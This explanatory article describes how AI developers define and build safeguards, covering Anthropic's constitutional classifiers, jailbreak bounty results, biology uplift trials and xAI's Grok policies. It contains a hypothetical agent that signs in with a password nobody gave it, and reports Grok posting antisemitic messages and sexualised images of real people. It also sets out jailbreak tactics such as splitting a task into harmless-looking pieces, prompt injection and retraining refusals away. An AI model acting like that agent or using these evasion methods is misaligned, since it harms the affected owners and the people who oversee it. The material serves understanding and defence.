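# What "safeguards" means to AI developers: restricting content and preventing dangerous or unlawful actions

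## The two things developers call safeguards

In artificial intelligence, a safeguard is any measure a developer takes to keep an AI system from causing or enabling a specified harm. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish long accounts of their safeguards, and governments have set up institutes to test them. Developers use the word for two kinds of protection, often in the same document. Some safeguards are meant to stop a chatbot from producing content such as slurs and sexual images, while others are meant to stop it from giving real help to someone who is trying to make a weapon or break into a computer network.

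A *content restriction* is a rule about what a system may say or show, and a developer applies it by looking at the words or images. *Misuse prevention* covers the measures that stop a user from getting real help with a dangerous or unlawful act. These measures depend on what the help makes possible, much more than how it is worded. A model can be strict in one respect and lax in the other. For example, a chatbot that declines every crude joke may still explain a hazardous laboratory procedure in scientific language, while one that is allowed to swear may refuse to help with nerve agents.

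Both notions developed around conversations between a person and a chatbot. Developers have since released *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. An agent can do harm that nobody requested. An *unauthorised action* is one an AI system takes through its tools that neither its user nor the owner of the affected system permitted. Chatbots rarely raised this problem because somebody had to act on their text before it had any effect.

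### Published definitions

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers take "to prevent users eliciting harmful information or actions from models". The institute, a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, wrote the definition for a five-step evaluation method set out in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The definition covers both harmful information, such as a recipe for a toxin, and harmful actions, such as those of an agent that a criminal directs against a bank. It excludes harm that a model does unprompted, because no user elicited it.

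The definition doesn't specify what counts as "harmful". The institute leaves that to the developer, who can start from its usage policy (the contractual rules on what customers may do with its models) and turn each rule into a requirement. If the policy forbids customers from using the model for malicious cyber attacks, the requirement is that safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. A ban on racist jokes could become a safeguard requirement in the same way, although the institute's own example is cyber attacks.

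Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) uses "Safeguards" as the name of a team at the company, which develops the Claude models, but gives no one-sentence definition of the word. The term is broad, since the team's duties cover child safety, election integrity, self-harm, political bias, spam, malware, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Across these areas, the team considers five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy.

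Before a release, however, the team runs different tests for different harms. For child exploitation or self-harm, it checks whether Claude's answers follow the usage policy; other models grade the answers and people review the grades. For weapons and cyber attacks, it works with governments and private firms to measure *uplift*, how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools such as web search. For political bias, it gives the model prompts from opposing viewpoints and compares the replies for factuality, comprehensiveness, equivalency and consistency. Using the name "safeguards" for all of this work hides the fact that an uplift test, unlike a comparison of political answers, requires some account of what an attacker could do without the model.

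The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with technical advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, has the broadest definition. Its glossary defines a safeguard as "a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". This covers malfunctions as well as misuse, because it isn't limited to harm caused by users. The techniques listed range from removing hazardous training data to watermarking, which doesn't block content but helps people recognise AI-generated material afterwards. Measures against offensive speech would fit the definition too, but the 2026 edition was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer covers bias, as the 2025 edition did.

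Their glossary also mixes the two notions in its entry on *jailbreaking*, the practice of finding inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should stop. They write that the purpose is to make a system "produce harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons". Such instructions are content because they consist of words, but the reason to withhold them is what a reader could do with them.

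The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, mostly writes "mitigations" where others write "safeguards", and limits its report to measures against "potential high-severity harms, especially those related to national security and public safety". The report covers weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber attacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as AI systems that conduct AI research by themselves, but not merely offensive content such as a racist joke. It also covers the model's own conduct, which the AI Security Institute's definition omits. A reader who checks a developer's statement about its safeguards against the wrong definition can badly misunderstand what the developer has promised.

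### Where the two senses come from

Social-media companies had moderated posts for years before the first popular chatbots, through departments usually called "trust and safety". Their staff write rules on hate speech, nudity and harassment, remove posts that break them, suspend accounts and hear appeals. AI companies adopted much of this system. The *Trust & Safety* collection in Anthropic's public help centre held eight articles, on subjects such as warnings and appeals, law-enforcement requests and reporting illegal content. Anthropic's *Safeguards* collection later held the same eight, with the new word substituted in two of the titles. One of the articles, *Our Approach to User Safety*, gives misinformation, objectionable content and hate speech as examples of harm, which would also fit a social network's rules.

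The other sense of "safeguards" concerns security. In arms control, the word has for decades meant the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It is uncertain whether AI developers borrowed the word from there, but their reasoning is similar. In September 2023 they began to publish policies that identify a dangerous capability, set a threshold for it, and require stronger controls once a model reaches the threshold. The December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the policies of twelve developers. All twelve contain measures against misuse of a released model, and eleven also contain measures against theft of the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it work. Microsoft's policy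 uses the phrase "security safeguards" for protection against theft, whereas the AI Security Institute explicitly excludes theft from its account of safeguards. METR notes that measures on a released model are effective only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure.

Even some of these security policies still use the older sense. Most concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research, but the policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer, also covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and that of the chip maker NVIDIA covers unlawful discrimination at scale. Cohere's earlier paper, *Unpacking AI safety for enterprises* (2023), described the safety of generative AI as a "chimera" of work on discrimination, misinformation, content moderation and fears about artificial general intelligence. Cohere put fairness at the centre and treated research on the control of advanced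 AI as speculative, which a developer could still present in 2023 as the sober view of the field.

Institutions have since moved in opposite directions. Anthropic has grouped more under the one name. By the time its *Safeguards* collection had grown to eighteen articles, it covered age checks, identity verification, rules for agents and a Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic also used the language of weapons control to recruit engineers for the team, in a post titled *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*.

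The British government did the opposite. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the new name merely reflected the priorities the staff had always had. That may be true of their daily work, but it is hard to reconcile with the remit Sunak gave them.

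### Offensive, dangerous, unlawful

People arguing about safeguards tend to switch between calling an answer offensive, dangerous and illegal, but these are separate properties. Offence depends on the audience, and a reader can usually judge it from the words or the picture alone. Danger depends on what somebody can do with the answer. Lawfulness depends on the country, and often on consent or permission, which a reader can't determine from the text. The hypothetical cases in the table combine these properties in different ways.

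| Case | Offensive? | Dangerous? | Unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a racist joke | Yes | Hardly, as a single joke | Varies; generally lawful in the United States |
| A user asks for a sexual fake of a real person | Often, though the picture may resemble a lawful nude | Yes, to the person shown | In some countries |
| A user asks politely how to enhance a pathogen | No | Potentially to very many people | The question itself usually is not |
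| A bookkeeping agent uses a password that nobody gave it | No | Depends on what the password opens | Possibly, as unauthorised access |

A content restriction handles the racist joke easily. The developer can write the rule, and a reviewer can apply it without knowing who the user is or what he wants. The rule will produce some *false positives*, legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks, such as a teacher's request for an explanation of racist propaganda. It will also miss prejudice that shows only across many answers. Cohere gives the example of a story generator that consistently writes slightly worse stories about women. A user who reads one or two of them would not notice. Misuse prevention allows the joke, because a person hardly needs a model to tell one, so the uplift is close to nil. It would apply if someone requested ten thousand such jokes to harass a particular family until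 they left the internet.

The two notions overlap for the sexual fake because making the picture is already the harm. Bengio and colleagues define non-consensual intimate imagery as sexual photos or videos of a person "created or distributed without their consent", but an image doesn't show whether the person consented. A developer that blocks all nudity will stop the fake, but will also block much art and medical illustration. One that permits adult images and screens only for gore or apparent minors may let the fake through. Misuse prevention catches it if the developer treats injury to one person as a harm worth preventing and checks whether the person is real and has consented. Measures limited to mass-casualty weapons and major cyber attacks, the Frontier Model Forum's focus, would miss it.

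The pathogen question contains no offensive language, so a filter for offensive language would miss it. Misuse prevention is meant for such cases, but they are difficult because the knowledge is *dual use*, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The Forum points out that the training data that lets a model assist with vaccine development could also help somebody modify a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues make the same point with a question about the weaknesses of national plans against biological attack, which a student, an official or a terrorist might ask in identical words.

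Developers therefore try to define how much help is too much. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability, which METR reproduces, is meaningful assistance that enables a novice to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A safeguard based on this threshold will still turn away some vaccine researchers. It can also miss a patient attacker who divides the task into harmless-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a would-be car thief who asks how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and which wires have to touch in another.

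Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to reconcile the month's invoices. One supplier's records sit behind a login. The agent finds the password in an old email that a colleague forwarded, signs in and finishes the job. Every message is civil and the owner's purpose is innocent, so there is nothing for a content restriction to block and no malicious user for misuse prevention to find. Nobody asked the agent to log in, so under the AI Security Institute's wording nobody has elicited a harmful action. The agent did, however, use the login without permission, and a safeguard can catch that only if it tracks what the agent is doing and what its user and the supplier have allowed. Even when the user means no harm, a malicious third party can hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

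### The basic measures

The usage policy comes first because it states what the other measures are for. It can forbid hate speech, weapons work and unattended purchases, so it serves both kinds of safeguard, but as a contract it cannot stop people who are willing to break it. To find gaps, Anthropic has outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety give the model difficult prompts and compare its answers with the policy. During the 2024 US election, this exercise with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, led Anthropic to add a banner that pointed users to an authoritative source of voting information. The banner addressed the risk that Claude's own information was out of date, and did not restrict anyone.

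A *refusal* is a response, learned in training, in which the model itself declines to do what a user asks. Developers train the model on examples of requests and suitable replies, including refusals. They then reward answers that human raters prefer or that another AI system rates well against written principles. Refusals are used both to restrict content and to prevent dangerous or unlawful actions, and they work best when the request makes the user's purpose clear. They work poorly when a flat "no" would itself do damage. For conversations about self-harm, Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would respond with care instead of declining to engage.

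Refusal training changes how a model behaves but doesn't remove what it knows. That is why jailbreaks work and why, according to the Frontier Model Forum, further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Too much refusal training makes models decline ordinary medical questions. Refusal training can also teach an agent to limit its own actions, such as by stopping at a login it doesn't have permission to use, though the Forum considers it an open question whether this works reliably.

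A *classifier* is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a defined category. The simplest version is an ordinary language model instructed to say whether a text is harmful. Custom-trained versions, such as Anthropic's narrow filters against chemical and biological weapons, take longer to build but cost less to run over heavy traffic. *Probes*, small programs that detect telltale patterns in the model's internal calculations, are cheaper still. All of them can serve either notion of safeguards, depending on the category the developer chooses, and a setting that catches more bad requests usually blocks more good ones. Developers can also use a classifier to steer a reply instead of ending the conversation. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, for example, the company can add instructions to Claude's prompt.

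Account enforcement acts on the user, whom Anthropic can warn or ban after looking at a pattern of behaviour. To find patterns, the company summarises individual conversations and analyses the summaries together, which reveals campaigns, such as automated influence operations, whose separate messages look harmless. Account enforcement prevents misuse better than single-message filters do, and it restricts content in the same way as suspensions on social media. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total does not measure attempted weapons work or hate speech, because the company also acts against breaches of its terms of service and use from regions it does not support.

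Access limits restrict who may use a model and what the model may access. A developer can release a powerful model to a small group before the public, or verify a medical researcher's identity and give her a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. The second arrangement, called *trusted access*, is a form of misuse prevention because it lets the developer consider who is asking when the wording of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate. Age checks serve a similar purpose for adult content.

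Limits on the model itself are the main defence against unauthorised actions. A developer can run an agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with restricted files and network connections, or require a person's approval before the agent executes code or opens sensitive data. Either would have stopped the bookkeeping agent at the supplier's login. These limits also make an agent less useful, since it cannot reconcile accounts it cannot reach, and an owner who has to approve every step may start approving without reading. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team develops monitoring "both for model misuse and misalignment", so the company also uses the word for a third problem, in which a system acts against what people intend.

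Most of these measures presume that the developer runs the model. Some developers publish the weights instead, and anyone can then run the model on a private computer, where the developer can't read the traffic or close the user's account. The published model keeps its trained refusals, but a user with modest skill can train them away. Removing dangerous material from the data before training is more durable. Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may reduce the model's useful knowledge.

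## Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so it can put a filter between a model and its users. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. These include a deployment standard, which is meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a security standard, which is meant to stop thieves from copying the weights. The deployment standard is the clearest example of misuse prevention without content moderation, because Anthropic wrote down which harms the standard leaves to other measures.

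### What the protections leave out

The ASL-3 standard comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to capability thresholds through what Anthropic calls if-then commitments. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models below the threshold fall under the ASL-2 standard. Anthropic trains these models to refuse dangerous requests but does not have to add the newer filters.

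Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model crossed this threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. The company could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, but it kept the option of withdrawing the standard.

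Anthropic says its deployment measures do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN weapons, which excludes offensive speech, or to defend against jailbreaks that work for only some questions. They also do not aim to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin, although the filter may block that question incidentally. At launch, the filter covered only biological weapons, while Anthropic considered adding others.

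Anthropic based the exclusions on the assumption that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Biosecurity specialists it consulted described weapons projects as long and prone to failure. If a filter let through one harmful question in twenty at random, someone who needed three particular answers would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting them all on the first attempt, and someone who needed twenty would almost certainly fail. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because an input that works on the first question will probably work on the others. Anthropic therefore concentrates on making universal jailbreaks rare. It concedes that its protection is weaker if a small amount of guidance is enough, or if an attacker takes a route to a weapon that it did not plan for.

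### How the classifiers work

The filters are called *constitutional classifiers*, after the "constitution", a plain-language list of what they should block and allow. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) and printed a list for chemical weapons. The forbidden topics cover acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around suppliers' checks. The permitted topics cover school chemistry, common medicines, cleaning products and very basic information about chemical weapons.

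The permitted list also includes creating a bomb, planning a school shooting, writing ransomware and making a non-consensual deepfake. The filter counts these as "harmless" because none of them concerns chemical weapons, so Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's other safeguards have to deal with them. The researchers trained one version of the classifier with the permitted list and another without it, and found that the list improved resistance to attack by more than 40%. They had capped the number of legitimate requests the filter could block, and a classifier that confuses harmless substances such as baking soda with nerve agents can stay under that cap only by letting more dangerous requests through.

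A language model without refusal training uses the list to write large numbers of sample requests and answers, both forbidden and permitted. Another model discards samples that are refusals. The researchers then vary the samples, such as by rephrasing and translating them, and add ordinary requests collected from contractors. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups instead of two, adding a middle group for uses that could be legitimate but also relate to weapons.

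The researchers then train language models on the labelled samples. In the 2025 system, one classifier checks the user's request and a second checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it. Claude produces text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate exceeds a set threshold.

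Let *y* be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *p*(*k*) be the classifier's estimate after *k* tokens. Training penalises the distance between *p*(*k*) and *y* at every *k*. As training goes on, the researchers gradually replace *p*(*k*) with the highest estimate up to token *k*, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. The system can still stop too late. In a check on 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, harmful information reached the user before the system stopped the answer in 1.17% of cases.

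Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes slower measures that supplement the classifiers. More powerful classifiers examine traffic afterwards, outside firms monitor forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a bounty programme pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic finds a jailbreak, it uses a language model to generate variations and retrains the classifier on them. In a trial on older attack data, this cut the attacks' success rate from 11% to 0.53%. Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days.

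### The tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered all CBRN weapons. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, they invited 405 people to attack it, and an estimated 183 actively took part. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single method that would make the model answer all ten test questions. A report could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When graders required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best participant got answers to only six questions across all of their reports.

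The prototype was safe partly because it refused too many requests to be practical. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the public chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable version for chemical weapons alone and tested it automatically on attacks that differed from those in its training data. Its classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86%, with refusal training as the only defence, to under 5%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

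A public challenge later showed that universal jailbreaks were still possible. Anthropic set participants eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filter on the first question, four got past it on all eight, taking at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Their answers usually had less detail than an unprotected model's, partly because participants moved on once an answer passed. The filter is a real obstacle, but if one of the four posts the method online, everyone else can skip the 50 hours, so the retraining scheme is as important as the filter.

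None of these participants attacked the classifiers that Anthropic put on Opus 4, which were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. Anthropic reported mostly automated results for these classifiers. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions, but only 64.6% of a public question set on hazardous knowledge and 72.3% of another on virology. Anthropic says that both public sets exclude the most dangerous material, so a well-aimed filter should let some of the questions through. This is plausible, but it means that outsiders can't use the public sets to check whether the filter covers what it should.

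### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes to the design. The new filter evaluates the answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. It also works in two stages to save money. First, a probe scores every conversation using a weighted sum of numbers Claude already computes while writing. Suspicious conversations then go to a separate classifier, and their final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

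Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, on a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a December 2025 trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 5.5% of traffic went on to the second stage. The whole system needed 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation.

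In the same trial, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% in January 2025, a fall of about 87%. They also report a rate of 0.073% for their rebuilt version of the previous generation, and the new rate is only about a third lower than that.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break the 2026 system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight questions. At the previous generation's rate of discovery, the same number of attempts would have produced about four serious weaknesses. The lower number is encouraging but could be luck. The bounty programme may also have missed a universal jailbreak. Its participants found none in an intermediate version, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

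### The cost to legitimate users

Even a very accurate filter will block mostly legitimate requests if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the rest. It would block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 benign ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked requests would be harmful. If each benign request came from a different person, about 10,000 legitimate users would be denied an answer.

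The filter may still be worth using, because most of the 10,000 lose a few minutes, while one of the 95 might have contributed to a mass killing. But a developer can't treat a blocked request as evidence of bad intent, and small changes in the rate of false positives affect many people. The table applies the rates that Anthropic's researchers measured to the same 10 million hypothetical requests, and assumes for simplicity that every refusal they counted was a mistake.

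| System | Share of requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN prototype, 2025 | about 44% | 4,400,000 |
| Improved CBRN version, 2025 | 1.74% | 174,000 |
| Chemical weapons only, 2025 | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| CBRN version, 2026 | 0.05% | 5,000 |

The two middle rows give some idea of the effect of widening the forbidden category. Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method for both, but one list covered chemical weapons and the other covered all CBRN weapons. The wider list stopped more than four times as many requests. The comparison is rough because the lists differed in other ways and 0.38% is an increase over the model's existing refusals.

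As the category widens, the additional requests it catches are also less and less likely to be harmful. Suppose the service in the example extended its ban from weapons to all detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, and this raised the number of harmful requests within the ban from 100 to 150 and the share of benign requests blocked from 0.1% to 1%. The filter would catch about 47 more harmful requests and block 90,000 more legitimate ones. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic did not tell the classifier to block anything that sounds dangerous.

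False positives mainly affect people who work in fields close to the forbidden subject. The chemical-weapons version wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so the problem may shrink. But after Anthropic retrained a filter against newly found jailbreaks, false positives on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

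An organisation whose work Anthropic's filter obstructs can apply for an exemption through trusted access. The company checks the applicant's legitimacy, security and record of following the usage policy. This suits a vaccine laboratory better than a novelist or a student working alone. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), the writer Kaj Sotala described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The reply broke off partway through a sentence about biological monitoring. Sotala guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had set off the filter.

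### Whether blocking text prevents the deed

The filters are worthwhile only if the text they block would have helped somebody build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. In the model, someone with a detailed answer completes a step 95% of the time, and someone with a half-detailed answer completes it 50% of the time. They assume that the best attackers get a detailed answer past the filter for 60% of steps and a half-detailed one for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

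Over 50 steps, the chance of success with an unprotected model is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. With the filter, it is 0.77 to the power of 50, or about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues put the typical reduction at five orders of magnitude and stress that the calculation is only an illustration. It treats the steps as independent, whereas a real person can notice a mistake and ask again. It also assumes that a good written answer is nearly all a novice needs.

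Two experiments with people bear on that last assumption. In the smaller one, Anthropic gave 24 novices up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model and a working jailbreak. Biosecurity experts graded the plans. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The jailbreak got past the filter but evidently made the model's answers worse. Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may reduce answer quality less, and eight people per group is a very small sample.

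*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work, not just plan it. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured roughly how much help a filter would have withheld.

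Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The model group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. In an analysis they devised after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied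 success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely and a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

The 95% in Sharma and colleagues' model looks far too high for those users that summer. Detailed text did not get a novice through most of the work, so withholding it could not have prevented much. The case for the filter therefore depends on other users and later models. A trained biologist can spot a wrong sequence and ask for a better one. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and a stock of materials, whereas Anthropic's smaller trial found an effect on planning. These points support Anthropic's decision to act before it was sure of the danger better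 than they support a claim that the filter was already preventing attacks.

### Checking that the filters are on

Until May 2025, developers told the public that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Over the following three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each announced that their strongest models might have them, and that safeguards made the models safe to release. Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that safety now depends on whether the safeguards work. He thinks Anthropic has a reasonable plan and decent evidence that its filter is robust, but not a complete argument for safety. His main doubt about the better companies is whether their protections, which seem adequate when enabled, are always enabled. An outsider can try a few questions on one product on one day, but only the company can see whether the filter runs on every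 product, on every partner's cloud service and for every exempted customer.

Anthropic had given a partial answer in its report three months earlier. The company committed to keeping an inventory of its models across all products, testing whether the safeguards behave consistently, and reviewing the whole argument at least once a year. If it learns of a change that could undermine the argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic also made a testable forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

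But only Anthropic can check most of this. The public version of the report is redacted, and the company keeps the details of the attacks it considers and of the arrangements on partners' platforms internal. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a full account would also instruct attackers. Anthropic also interprets its own standard. The policy requires a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it, which the company takes to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It explicitly rejects the reading that safeguards must be 100% effective. That is sensible, since no filter could meet that test, but it leaves Anthropic to decide how large an obstacle has to be.

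Critics have a stronger example in the security standard on which the filters depend. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote so that protection against theft no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Stein-Perlman presumes that the company could not meet the old requirement, and considers the exclusion dubious because an outside hacker can often gain an insider's access.

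### The thresholds in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and much of the new version depends on what competitors do. But according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever other developers do. These protections, which include classifiers, access controls and security controls, began in 2025 as a removable precaution and are now a fixed minimum for such models.

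The 2026 policy also responds to the problem of verification. It requires regular Risk Reports on Anthropic's models. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has sections on selecting reviewers and on the access they get. A reviewer with enough access could check whether the filters were running, which the public cannot do.

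Anthropic has also redefined CB-2, a higher threshold for models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. The threshold was previously described in terms of assistance to expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under version 3.3 of the policy, from May 2026, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' published terms, traces the change through the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the technical report released with the model. In the card, Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But the new threshold appears harder to meet, because a model could greatly help a competent team long before it could replace the world's best specialists.

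## Grok: loose rules on speech and unlawful images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, advertises few limits on what its chatbot Grok may say, but it filters questions about biological and chemical weapons. Much of Grok's output is public. The chatbot has its own account on X, the social network Musk also controls, where users can question it or ask it to alter a photograph, and it posts the result for everyone to see. In July 2025 that account posted antisemitic messages. Around the turn of 2026 it posted sexualised images of real people, some of them children.

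### What xAI restricts

When xAI introduced Grok in November 2023, it promised a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", according to an article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Musk has treated outside pressure for stricter rules as censorship. When the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into Grok's images in January 2026, he replied that the UK wanted any excuse to censor, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026).

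xAI sets out its rules on weapons in a separate document. In xAI's framework of August 2025, the company described a "basic refusal policy", under which Grok declines requests that show "clear intent to engage in criminal activity which poses risks of severe harm". It promised stronger safeguards for requests that could lead to terrorism, mass violence or weapons of mass destruction.

xAI's framework of December 2025 kept this policy and added detail. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI listed the steps at which Grok must not give substantial help. These include planning an attack, getting around supply controls, obtaining or producing the agent, and certain laboratory methods for pathogens that infect animals. AI filters watch conversations for these "narrow topics" and return a short message declining to answer. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted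 questions in an internal test. As with Anthropic's filter, such a rate offers little protection once somebody finds a universal jailbreak.

xAI relied only on its basic refusal policy to guard against cyber attacks. Outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional, and the company had not yet worked out which steps of an attack it could block.

xAI's current framework, from June 2026, reverses the emphasis. It calls cyber offence a core risk and accepts that frontier models can provide "meaningful uplift in reconnaissance, exploit development, operational planning" and the running of attacks. xAI trains Grok to refuse such requests and adds moderation filters and monitoring. The section on biological and chemical weapons has become vaguer and no longer contains the list of steps or the limit of one in 20, though xAI still aims to prevent use "for the development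 or proliferation of weapons of mass destruction" and still applies classifiers to these topics. Grok is also supposed to decline requests that show clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". Taken literally, that would rule out much vaccine research, so xAI presumably means something narrower.

xAI's own tests suggest that Grok resists misuse well in chat but poorly as an agent. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a compliance rate that rounds to zero for harmful chat requests, and only 1% or 2% when the user adds a jailbreak. The compliance rate was 30% on AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, attackers succeeded 33% of the time.

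Outside reviewers have been harsher. Stein-Perlman titled his review of the August 2025 document *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, although he objected mainly to how it treats deceptive models and thought its weak plan against misuse mattered much less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, ranked xAI seventh in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, down from fourth, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

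### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

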